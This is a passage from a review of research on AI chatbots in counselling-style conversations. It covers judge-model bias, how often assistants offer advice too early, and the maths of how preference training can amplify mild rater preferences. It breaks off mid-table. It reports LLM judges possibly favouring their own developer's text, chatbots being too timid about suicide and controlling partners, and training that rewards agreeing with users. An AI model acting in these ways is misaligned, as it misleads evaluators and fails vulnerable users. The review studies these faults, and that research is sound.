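*Interactive Agents* (Qiu and Lan, 2024) gives the clearest warning about LLM judges. In the study, GPT-4 played both counsellor and client in 1,000 simulated sessions. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat then scored these and 550 real counselling sessions on the observer WAI. The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Subscale | Simulated sessions | Real sessions |
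| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | 6.05 (0.27) | 5.51 (0.74) |
| Task | 6.19 (0.42) | 5.70 (0.69) |
| Bond | 5.95 (0.19) | 5.81 (0.51) |

The higher scores show at most that the transcripts contained more of the behaviour that usually goes with an alliance. Qiu and Lan take them as a sign of a stronger alliance, which is hard to accept because the simulated sessions had no client to form one with.

The judge may have rated text more highly because it reads like a model's. A model playing a counsellor tends to state goals explicitly, summarise and express appreciation, and a model playing a client tends to confirm that the counselling is helping. A real client may change the subject, give very short answers or be working on a goal that neither person has stated. If the judge relies on explicit statements of agreement, it will find more of them in the simulated conversations.

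The simulated sessions might also have been better, which would explain some of the higher score. They averaged 13 turns and the real ones 40, so they had less time to go wrong. GPT-4's instructions were based on Hill's three stages, which some of the real counsellors may not have followed. A filter also rejected any counsellor reply that contained a numbered list or was longer than 200 Chinese characters, so the simulation excluded two common habits of assistants.

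Whatever the explanation, the narrow spread is a problem for a researcher who wants to use the scores to compare two assistants. The bond scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so most were within a fifth of a point of the average, and the judge hardly distinguished one simulated session from another.

Qiu and Lan also compared judges with people on a simpler task. Three professional counsellors chose the better of two chatbot replies throughout 291 conversations, and GPT-4o made the same choice 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The counsellors also shared the judges' preference for chatbots trained on the simulated sessions. This suggests that the simulated data had merit, but the comparison was with other chatbots, not with human counsellors.

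### MindEval's alliance score

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the digital health company Sword Health, tested judge bias more directly. One model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model under test plays the clinician, and a judge scores the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five scales. One scale covers therapeutic relationship and alliance, defined as building and maintaining a collaborative relationship. The others cover clinical accuracy, ethics, responsiveness to the patient, and faults typical of AI, such as verbosity.

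Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged twelve models on 50 conversations each, with 20 turns per conversation. Alliance scores ranged from 2.28 for a small Qwen model to 4.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6, and no model averaged 4 across all five scales. These models are about a year old, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

When Pombal and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5, GPT-5's rank as a clinician rose by 1.58 places on average, and its rank improved in 72% of conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Gemini's rank fell slightly. Some judges may therefore favour their own text, but not all do. Both judges ranked the 12 models in much the same order as the original judge, agreeing on 91% and 86% of pairs.

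Longer replies didn't always score higher. When the clinician models had to keep each turn under four sentences, average scores rose, although the best scores fell.

Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists rate 60 conversations and compared their ratings with the judge's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 between pairs of psychologists and from 0.16 to 0.42 between the judge and individual psychologists. It was 0.38 between the judge and the psychologists' average. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the average agreed on which of two conversations was better about 69% of the time.

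The judge did as well as another psychologist would have, but that is a low standard because the psychologists agreed so little with each other. These figures are for the overall score. Pombal and colleagues say that agreement on the separate scales varied somewhat but was generally high, by the same low standard.

MindEval's simulated patients make it less suitable for studying early advice. According to the psychologists, the patients shared information freely and accepted suggestions straight away. Such patients would rarely resist bad advice, so a judge would have to notice the poor fit without their help. One psychologist did notice a similar problem, complaining that the clinician models produced all the solutions without first asking for the patient's ideas.

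### How far clinicians agree

If experts disagree about a reply, a judge can't match them all. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four models to invented mental health messages. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scoring guide and discuss it, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

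Individual raters agreed poorly with one another on all eight measures. The intraclass correlation was highest for active listening, at 0.30, followed by practical, encouraging next steps, at 0.27. It was 0.20 for empathy and lowest, at 0.09, for whether the reply made its limits as an AI clear.

The psychiatrists disagreed systematically, with one's average empathy score 1.24 points higher than another's. In interviews, one said they looked first for anything that could hurt someone, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third wanted replies to allow for the user's culture and circumstances. These priorities are all reasonable, but they lead to different scores for the same reply. The psychiatrist who looked first for harm gave the highest ratings overall, because a reply could be safe without exploring anything.

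The low correlations may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Ratings typically differed from the three-person average by about half a point, which isn't much on a five-point scale. When most replies are of similar quality, even small differences between raters produce a low intraclass correlation. The psychiatrists also saw only single replies, so they couldn't check whether the assistant asked more later.

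Averaging the three ratings would raise the reliability for active listening to 0.56. Jafari and colleagues object that an average may represent a view no psychiatrist holds. This matters most when raters want opposite things, such as more questions or immediate practical help. Averaging their ratings could reward a mediocre mixture of the two, and a judge fitted to the averages would learn to reward it too.

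Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. *VERA-MH* (2026), which tests how safely chatbots respond in mental health conversations, split its rating guide into limited questions that raters answer in a set order. Clinicians using it had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, and LLM judges agreed with them at least as well. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), agreement among four raters was 0.82 on which stage of recognising the problem a model had reached, but only 0.37 on emotional support.

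A language model can probably tell whether the user had answered any questions before the first tip about as well as a person can. Whether the advice was premature is a broader question. If the model records the facts separately from that judgment, researchers can apply different standards of prematurity without running it again.

### Checks before trusting a judge

A model judge's agreement with people should be reported alongside how well people agree with each other. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* provides a good template, comparing each clinician with the majority of the others and then the model with the clinicians' majority. In one comparison cited by *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with people at 0.57 after correction for chance, while two people agreed with each other at 0.84. For ratings of early advice,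 the comparison should use conversations with assistants and that specific rating, since good agreement on an overall score can hide poor agreement on one part of it.

The test set should include conversations where nothing is wrong, unlike the rupture scenarios. The melatonin question and the six-hundred-word opening would both work, because a judge that flags early advice in either one is relying on where the advice appears rather than on the content of the conversation.

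Editing transcripts can show what affects a judge's ratings. Moving the sleep tips from turn 2 to turn 8 should lower the rating for premature advice but worsen the phone tip's rating for fit. Rewriting a human counsellor's replies in an assistant's polished style, without changing the questions or suggestions, should not affect the scores. If the scores rise, the judge is rewarding style, which could help explain why the simulated sessions scored higher than the real ones.

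Researchers should also use several judges from different developers and keep each judge from rating its own replies, as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) did with four judges. Those judges ranked models fairly consistently but differed in how high they scored them, so a threshold for a "good" score may not carry over from one judge to another. The Imperial College study of premature problem-solving used only one judge, so its rankings are easier to trust than its exact counts.

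Researchers could get information missing from the transcript by asking users, a week after the conversation, whether each tip was new, possible and worth trying. They could then compare the answers with the judge's ratings of fit.

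## How often do assistants offer solutions too early?

Assistants suggest more and ask less than trained therapists do, but the evidence doesn't establish a single rate for how often they offer solutions too early. The closest measure comes from the Imperial College study, in which two models averaged 0.71 premature solutions per conversation and another averaged 4.29. That study used simulated help-seekers, and at least three of its four models date from 2025.

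### More suggestions and fewer questions

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of human therapists with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are now old models. Its method, BOLT, starts from transcripts of 259 counselling conversations in public videos, most of them motivational interviewing. Other researchers had already judged 155 to be high quality and 104 low quality.

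Chiu and colleagues told each model to act as a professional therapist in two tasks. In the first, it wrote the next reply in a real transcript. In the second, it held a whole conversation of up to 20 turns with a client played by GPT-4, which was told to imitate the client in a transcript as if they were meeting a different therapist.

A GPT-based classifier then labelled each reply with whichever of 13 behaviours it contained. The table gives the percentage of replies with each of six behaviours.

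| Behaviour | Good human sessions | Poor human sessions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem-solving | 21.2 | 30.5 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 34.4 |
| Planning | 16.9 | 17.2 | 57.1 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| Questions about experiences | 48.9 | 39.1 | 29.8 | 29.9 | 48.2 | 40.7 |
| Questions about emotions | 13.3 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
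| Reflections on needs | 26.2 | 20.6 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Reflections on strengths | 12.8 | 6.2 | 39.1 | 32.1 | 24.0 | 21.9 |

GPT-4 offered solutions in 57.8% of its replies, compared with an average of 25.9% for the human therapists, and did so far more often than therapists did even in the poor sessions. It also reflected what clients said more often than the therapists did, but asked fewer questions.

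The size of the gap is doubtful. The supplement also groups the replies by what the client had just done, such as sharing a negative emotion or describing an experience. GPT-4 offered solutions in at most 41.1% of replies in each of these six groups, which is hard to reconcile with 57.8% overall. But it exceeded the human average in all six, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

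The classifier also made many errors. Its macro-F1 was 57.7%, compared with 14.1% for random labels and 100% for a classifier that finds every instance of every behaviour with no false alarms. The true gaps between people and models are probably larger than the measured ones if the classifier made the same mistakes with both, but they could be smaller if it misread the models' polished style. In a separate word count, the models' replies did contain more words related to goals, problem-solving and planning.

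The models do more problem-solving partly because they include more behaviours in each reply. Adding up the rates for all 13 behaviours gives an average of about 3.4 different behaviours per reply for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the therapists. Problem-solving and planning made up 34% of GPT-4's behaviours and 21% of the therapists', a smaller difference than the table suggests. Questions of all kinds made up 11% of GPT-4's behaviours and 29% of the therapists'. Fuller replies should have left room for more questions, so the shortage of questions is a more convincing finding than the excess of problem-solving.

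Scholich, Barr and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, found much the same pattern without an automatic classifier. They wrote two scripts of five or six messages each. In the first, someone is caught between a girlfriend and family. In the second, someone describes depression and social anxiety and later mentions suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists typed a reply to every message, and the researchers sent the same messages to the May 2024 versions of chatbots including ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. Two people coded the replies.

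| Average across both scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Requests to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Teaching about psychology | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The chatbots made about 2.5 times as many suggestions as the therapists, which could be because they wrote 3.6 times as much. But they also asked the user to say more only half as often, and longer replies can't explain that. One therapist complained that Pi gave opinions on the couple without knowing whether they had met last week or three years ago.

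The messages in each script were fixed in advance, so a therapist who asked a good question never got an answer to it. The difference in questions would probably matter more in a live conversation, where the answers could change the advice.

### Did the solutions come earlier?

A helper can offer many solutions without offering any too early, so timing has to be measured as well as frequency. Chiu and colleagues also recorded the turn in which each behaviour first appeared. GPT-4 began problem-solving at turn 7.8 on average and the therapists at turn 8.3, which was not a significant difference. However, GPT-4 began planning significantly earlier than the therapists, by 2.6 turns.

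However, the 7.8 figure averages two different tasks. When GPT-4 wrote single replies in a real transcript, its first solution came at turn 10.3 on average. When it ran the whole conversation, its first solution came at turn 5.4. The other three models averaged between 5.6 and 6.5 in whole conversations, and all four offered their first solution significantly earlier than the therapists did. Whole conversations are the better test of how early assistants offer solutions, because in the real transcripts a human therapist had already set the pace.

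Nearly everything else also happened sooner in those conversations. On average, GPT-4 first asked about the client's experiences at turn 1.7 and first reflected on the client's needs at turn 2.0, compared with 2.9 and 6.2 for the therapists. A typical conversation therefore included a question and a reflection, with a chance for the simulated client to respond to them, before the first solution. Many of these solutions would not count as premature by the measures of position described earlier. Averages can't show how many conversations began with a solution, or whether three turns of exploration were enough.

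The human sessions also suggest caution about timing, because good and poor therapists would have been hard to tell apart by the position of their first solution alone. It came at turn 8.7 in the good sessions and 8.0 in the poor ones. The therapists differed more in how much they reflected and how soon they started reflecting. Reflections on needs, for example, first appeared at turn 4.4 in good sessions and 8.1 in poor ones.

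### Counting premature solutions directly

Fonseca and colleagues counted premature solutions directly, rather than inferring them from a count of all solutions. Their scenario was an acute crisis in which a carer had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and had no family or friends to turn to.

GPT-4.1 played seven such carers, who differed in personality, resilience, coping style, confidence in their own coping, and reactance (a tendency to resist being told what to do). One pair differed only in gender and another only in age (59 and 91). The profiles affected the conversations. Four models that had not seen the profiles rated the carers' traits from transcripts, and their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the traits the researchers had specified.

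Each carer then talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2, for up to ten turns per model. The researchers gave the models only a minimal default instruction, so that the results would reflect the models rather than a company's finished product. GPT-5.4 judged the 28 transcripts.

| Average per conversation | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek V3.2 |
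| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premature problem-solving | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 0.71 |
| Rushing past emotion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False understanding | 0 | 0.57 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Talk-to-listen ratio | 1.84 | 1.88 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| Words per turn | 313 | 354 | 587 | 276 |
| Crisis skills (out of 36) | 22.9 | 31.1 | 19.6 | 28.3 |

Claude and DeepSeek averaged 0.71 turns marked as premature solutions over seven conversations, or five turns each, so each had at least two conversations without any. GPT-4.1 had seven marked turns, and Mistral had 30 of the study's 47.

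The conversations seem to have ended well before the ten-turn limit, so these counts represent a larger share of turns than the limit suggests. An average of 4.3 turns per conversation exceeded the study's 160-word limit, and these made up 89% of all turns, which implies about five assistant turns per conversation, or roughly 136 in total. The judge marked about a third of all assistant turns as premature problem-solving, including most of Mistral's but fewer than one in five of the other models'.

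Fonseca and colleagues conclude that all four models tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation. The evidence is strong for Mistral and much weaker for the others. The models differed clearly overall (F(3,18) = 19.71, p < 0.001), but the confidence intervals for GPT-4.1, Claude and DeepSeek overlap almost completely, so those three can't be ranked on early advice from this study.

Talking too much was more consistent across models, all of which wrote more than the carer did. Fonseca and colleagues argue that this is a particular problem in a crisis, because acute stress makes it harder for people to take in new information.

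The judge found no replies in any conversation that moved on from an emotional message without first acknowledging the feeling (the zeros in the table). When these models gave advice too early, they had already acknowledged the carer's feelings. The assistant that gave seven tips to the woman with the sleepless nights also did this, first telling her that it sounded exhausting. A measure that checked only for acknowledgement would miss the problem with that reply.

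"False understanding" in the table is a form of empty acknowledgement, in which the assistant claims in general terms to understand someone's feelings but doesn't show it by reflecting what they said. Mistral did this 2.71 times per conversation, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek never did.

The scenario limits how far the counts apply elsewhere. There are strong reasons to listen before planning on the day of a dementia diagnosis, and the judge's instructions reflected that. The same models might give fewer premature solutions to a user with a practical problem, or the judge might be less strict about them. Each carer also had only one conversation with each model, and no human clinician checked the judge's marks. The judge and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, although GPT-4.1 did not have the best count or overall score.

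The experts in the rupture study also complained that newer models (ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3) offered solutions too early, though these models may still behave differently from older ones.

### Early solutions and the carers' mood

The study found no sign that Mistral's early solutions left carers feeling worse than carers who used the other models. GPT-5.4 estimated each carer's stress and emotions from their first two and last two messages, and the four models did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

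The average drop in negative emotion doesn't correspond to the number of premature solutions either. On a five-point scale, negative emotion fell by 0.51 points with Mistral, 0.63 with DeepSeek and 1.01 with GPT-4.1. It fell by only 0.23 with Claude, which had one of the lowest counts of premature solutions and the highest score for crisis skills.

This is poor evidence that early advice does no harm. With seven carers per model, the study could detect only large differences. A language model played the carers, and Fonseca and colleagues warn that a simulated carer may appear calmer because it adopts the assistant's wording. The carer's profile also mattered a lot, since differences between carers explained 45% to 56% of the variation in emotional change.

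The carers were simulated by GPT-4.1, so they also had nothing at stake. A real carer who spent the evening filling in forms on an assistant's advice might regret it the next morning.

The judge model rated support for the carer's autonomy at 3.76 out of 7 for Mistral and between 4.90 and 5.29 for the other models. It also rated Mistral much higher on making carers feel incapable. These ratings are consistent with the idea that early solutions reduce a person's control over the problem. However, the same judge model also counted the solutions, so it may have marked a reply down on one measure because of a fault on another.

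### When assistants hold back

Assistants can also be too cautious. In Scholich and colleagues' second script, the user mentioned suicide. The therapists said they would have become far more directive at that point, for instance by telling the person to go to an emergency department, but the chatbots became less directive. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and only three of the seven chatbots tested gave a specific emergency number. The therapists had criticised the same chatbots for being too directive about the girlfriend.

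A larger study found a similar reluctance in advice about relationships. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum with replies from four inexpensive models. One measure, a "leave ratio" that is higher when a reply contains more language about leaving the relationship, averaged 0.58 for the comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models.

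The gap between the forum's commenters and the models was widest in the 153 threads where at least 70% of the substantial comments leaned towards leaving, mostly because of controlling behaviour, infidelity or threats to safety. The top comments in these threads had a leave ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.34 to 0.57 for the models.

Even when the models identified harm, they recommended leaving less often than the commenters did. On the 891 posts where all four models put the problem in a category that implied harm, their average leave ratio was 0.39, against 0.64 for the comments. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

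GPT-4.1-nano's reply is timid, but it still proposes two courses of action without asking whether the woman is afraid of her husband or whether raising the subject would be safe. An assistant can therefore be too quick to offer solutions and too hesitant about the serious ones in the same reply. In such a case, asking questions first might lead to firmer advice.

Another example fits the complaint about early solutions less well. Someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more. The top comment proposed dividing it in proportion to income, while a model replied with therapeutic language about honouring boundaries around financial security. This user needed a practical answer. If a developer discouraged solutions in every conversation, such replies could become more common.

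The forum is not a standard of good advice, and van Nuenen doesn't treat it as one. Its voting system rewards blunt verdicts, and commenters were most certain about posts that fitted a familiar story. They see only one side of a relationship and usually answer without asking questions. Many of their comments would also count as premature if they were coded by the same criteria as assistants' replies.

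### Are models directive by default?

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) looked inside two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, to see which of 17 clinician traits they have by default. The traits included a directive stance and an exploratory stance. The results seem at first to contradict the counts of suggestions.

Their method uses "persona vectors". A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers instructed it to write some replies that showed a trait and some that didn't, and subtracted the average numbers for the second set from those for the first:

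persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers while it writes should make the trait stronger. A judge model scored how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100, with and without the vector. Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if the model already showed it strongly without the vector, scoring at least 70, and the vector added no more than 10 points.

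The same six clinician traits were natural in both models, including empathy, trustworthiness and recognising ruptures. Being directive and being exploratory were not among them. A psychologist who had not seen the results had classed being directive as undesirable and being exploratory as desirable in moderation.

The result for exploration agrees with the other studies. The models showed empathy without being prompted but did not explore as much, much like the assistants that acknowledged the carers' feelings and then gave advice.

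The result for directiveness may not conflict with them either. A reply can list five things that a user "could try" without taking charge, just as polite wording can keep advice from counting as persuasion under the MITI. A trait can also score below 70 and still be common, since the threshold identifies strong habits and is a poor guide to how many suggestions a model makes.

The test also measured exploration poorly. The judge saw only single replies, so a model got no credit for questions it would have asked in its next turn. The prompts also invited answers, such as one in which a person describes avoiding company and asks, "Is that social anxiety?" Both models are small, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies as well as Qwen's.

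### Making the assistant explore first

How often a model gives early advice seems to depend partly on its instructions. When Chiu and colleagues added a sentence telling each model to focus less on offering possible solutions, the share of GPT-4's replies that contained problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, about the average for human therapists. (The starting figure is lower than the 57.8% in the main comparison.) Both Llama 2 models also offered fewer solutions, but GPT-3.5's share hardly changed, from 40.1% to 39.2%.

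Instructing the models to ask more questions worked for the GPT models but not for the Llama 2 models. The share of replies with questions about experiences rose from 29.9% to 57.0% for GPT-4 and from 31.4% to 43.9% for GPT-3.5. It fell slightly for the larger Llama 2 model and by almost eight percentage points for the smaller one. These experiments did not test whether the extra questions were good ones. Few people in distress would think to write such an instruction, so the models' default behaviour matters more for most users.

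A more elaborate system can control the order of a whole session. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study led by Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University, in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and prompted the chatbot to move on. The chatbot had to establish a connection and work out the problem before offering an intervention. Sessions averaged 49 messages, which left far more room for exploration than a few long replies would.

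Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on a standard scale of skill in this therapy, where the maximum score is 66 and 40 is acceptable. Herbener's team compared the results with 18 earlier studies of human practitioners. The chatbot averaged 38.1 after adjustment, and the practitioners averaged 40.3. The chatbot did not differ significantly from the practitioners in the six best studies.

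This is the most favourable comparison with human helpers here, and the only one with real users in live conversations. It is still indirect, because the practitioners had different clients and different raters. The raters also knew they were reading a chatbot's work, and they scored text using a scale designed for recordings. Sessions varied a lot around the average, and only 30 of the 65 reached the acceptable score.

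The chatbot did better than the practitioners on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting the treatment to them. These weaknesses remained even though the system made it work out the problem first. Controlling the order of a session can prevent advice in the first reply, but the assistant also has to use what it learns.

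## Does preference-based training reward early solutions?

Preference-based training probably does reward early solutions, although the direct evidence is about questions rather than advice. In three comparisons using small models, this training cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter. Preference data also tend to favour direct answers over clarifying questions, by modest margins that vary between datasets. Preference-based training can also reward agreeing with users, which leads to the opposite error of comforting people without helping them.

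### From choices to behaviour

The reward model, which scores replies during preference-based training, usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links choices to scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give it in this form:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

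Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Only the gap between them matters, and a gap of zero means that people choose each reply half the time.

Suppose one reply to the woman who can't sleep gives her seven tips, and the other asks, "What keeps you awake?" If raters choose the tips 60% of the time, the gap in reward is

r_tips − r_question = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Training then pushes the assistant towards high scores, but with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. For each message, training looks for the probabilities π(y) of the possible replies y that maximise

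average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The starting model is π₀, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over replies y from the new model π. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A larger weight β penalizes the same divergence more heavily. Without a penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring reply.

To find the best probabilities, we set the derivative for each reply to zero, while requiring that the probabilities add up to 1. This gives

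π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two replies:

π(tips) / π(question) = π₀(tips) / π₀(question) × e^((r_tips − r_question)/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give the tips or ask the question, and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of giving the tips to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model would then give the tips about 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the question. Even a model that began by asking nine times out of ten would give the tips about 86% of the time after training. A model that started at even odds would match the raters' 60:40 split only if β were 1.

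Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the choices themselves. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, apply it to emotional support. For each pair of replies, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

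DPO leads to the same result. If raters choose the tips in 60% of pairs, the average loss is lowest when β times the change in the log odds of tips over the question equals ln 1.5. With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the final odds are again 58 to 1 in favor of tips.

These are the odds at the mathematical optimum, and real training usually stops before reaching it. A reply can also contain both tips and a question. The calculation shows only that a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

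### What a rater can't see

A question's value comes mostly from the exchange that follows it. As an illustration, suppose a tip that fits is worth 10 points to the woman, and the effort of answering a question subtracts 1 point. A tip has a one in five chance of fitting if the assistant guesses, and a four in five chance once she has explained her nights. An immediate tip is then worth 2 points on average, and asking first is worth 8 − 1 = 7 points. A rater who scores each reply by the help it already contains would give the tip 2 points and the question none, and would therefore prefer the tip even though asking first helps her more on average.

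The rater may also overestimate the tips. To someone who doesn't know that the phone is a monitor, all seven look sensible, including the one about leaving it outside the bedroom. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that non-experts who judge a single step tend to agree on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. The resulting data favour replies that are immediately relevant.

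A rater could imagine how the conversation would continue, and an experienced counsellor probably would. The problem should also be smaller when the person choosing wrote the message, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. The woman would know that the phone tip was useless, but she would still vote before trying the other tips or finding out how the assistant would have used her answer.

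### The *Grounding Gaps* experiment

Shaikh and colleagues tested how preference training affects the questions a model asks, using models that are now old. They counted three kinds of grounding acts, which are utterances that build shared understanding. Follow-up questions ask for more about something the person said, clarifying questions check what the person meant, and acknowledgements are messages, such as "I see", that only show the person was heard.

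The study used 100 conversations from each of three collections. In the first, crowdworkers who had completed a tutorial on emotional support talked to people in difficulty. In the second, teachers taught English, and in the third, people tried to persuade others to give to charity. For each message from a supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the preceding conversation and wrote its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the messages.

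| Percentage of messages | Follow-ups: people | GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: people | GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions: people | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the English teachers did, but in emotional support, where exploration matters most for this topic, it asked well under half as many as the human supporters.

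The model also tended to ask follow-up questions at different moments from the supporters, with a kappa of only 0.12 for agreement on when to ask. For comparison, two people who worked as therapists or counsellors each wrote the next message in 50 of the conversations, and their agreement was 0.36. So the model did worse than a second person would have, but even professionals often disagreed about when to ask.

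GPT-3.5's developer had not published enough about its training to show where the gap came from, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B. They first trained it on example conversations, then used DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons in which a language model rather than a person had judged the replies. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and repeated the emotional-support test on each one.

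The first stage had no clear effect on agreement with the human supporters, but agreement fell as preference training went on. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, an average of −0.79.

A correlation of −0.79 shows that the decline was fairly steady, but not that it was large. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the second, agreement fell from 0.18 to 0.15 on follow-up questions and from 0.27 to 0.19 on acknowledgements. These figures are uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction and come from a single training run, which started from the version with the highest agreement. That version may have scored well partly by luck, so a later one might have scored lower anyway. However, luck alone would be more likely to cause a sudden drop than a steady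 decline.

### Fewer follow-ups, but not always fewer acknowledgements

The paper's abstract reports fewer grounding acts after preference training, but the separate counts are more complicated. Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on preferences from real people. One used DPO and another used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a model using a reward model's scores. The table gives the share of messages containing each act in the emotional-support test.

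| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human supporters | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama before preference training | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Llama after DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama after PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions fell in all three comparisons, by 20% to 26%. Acknowledgements fell slightly in Llama but rose sharply in Mistral. Clarifying questions were too rare to show much. Mistral's total for the three acts increased from 32.6% to 36.0% of messages, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that preference training improved its grounding.

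The Mistral result resembles what Fonseca and colleagues found in conversations with simulated carers, where assistants reliably acknowledged feelings but often didn't explore the problem. The resemblance is limited because *Grounding Gaps* counts a message as an acknowledgement only if it does nothing else, so a model that writes more of these messages isn't giving more tips in them.

None of these counts includes advice, which is the experiment's main weakness for this question. A model that asks fewer follow-up questions might give more solutions, but it might also offer more sympathy or general remarks. Shaikh and colleagues did read 160 cases where a human supporter used a grounding act and GPT-3.5 did not. In the largest group, about 44% of the cases, the supporter acknowledged what the other person had said, while the model tended to go straight to suggestions. In another case, someone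 explained that they had no close friends because they didn't trust people. The supporter asked whether they meant family or people in general, while GPT-3.5 gave a short lecture on how trust works.

Preference training also accounts for only part of the shortage of questions. Before either stage of training, 15.6% of Llama's messages contained follow-up questions, compared with 27.9% of the human supporters' messages. Across the three comparisons, between a fifth and a third of the final gap appeared during preference training, and the rest existed before it.

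Shaikh and colleagues then looked for a cause in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. So when only one of two replies contained a question, that reply was preferred at most 43% of the time. The 60:40 split in the worked example is close to what this dataset implies.

But the count included every question, even a closing "Would you like more ideas?", and didn't adjust for length. Some replies with questions may have lost because they were short or evasive. The paper also gives 18.35% as the share of all UltraFeedback samples containing a question, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

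Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 offered solutions about twice as often as human therapists, and they also suspected that preference training was the cause. They didn't test this, so their study is evidence of the habit but not of its cause.

### What people choose in later datasets

Later studies examine many more preference datasets and give a more mixed picture. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between chosen and rejected replies in seven datasets, without deciding in advance what they would be.

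Movva and colleagues first turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recurring features, to find up to 32 kinds of difference in each dataset. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, and estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

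| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
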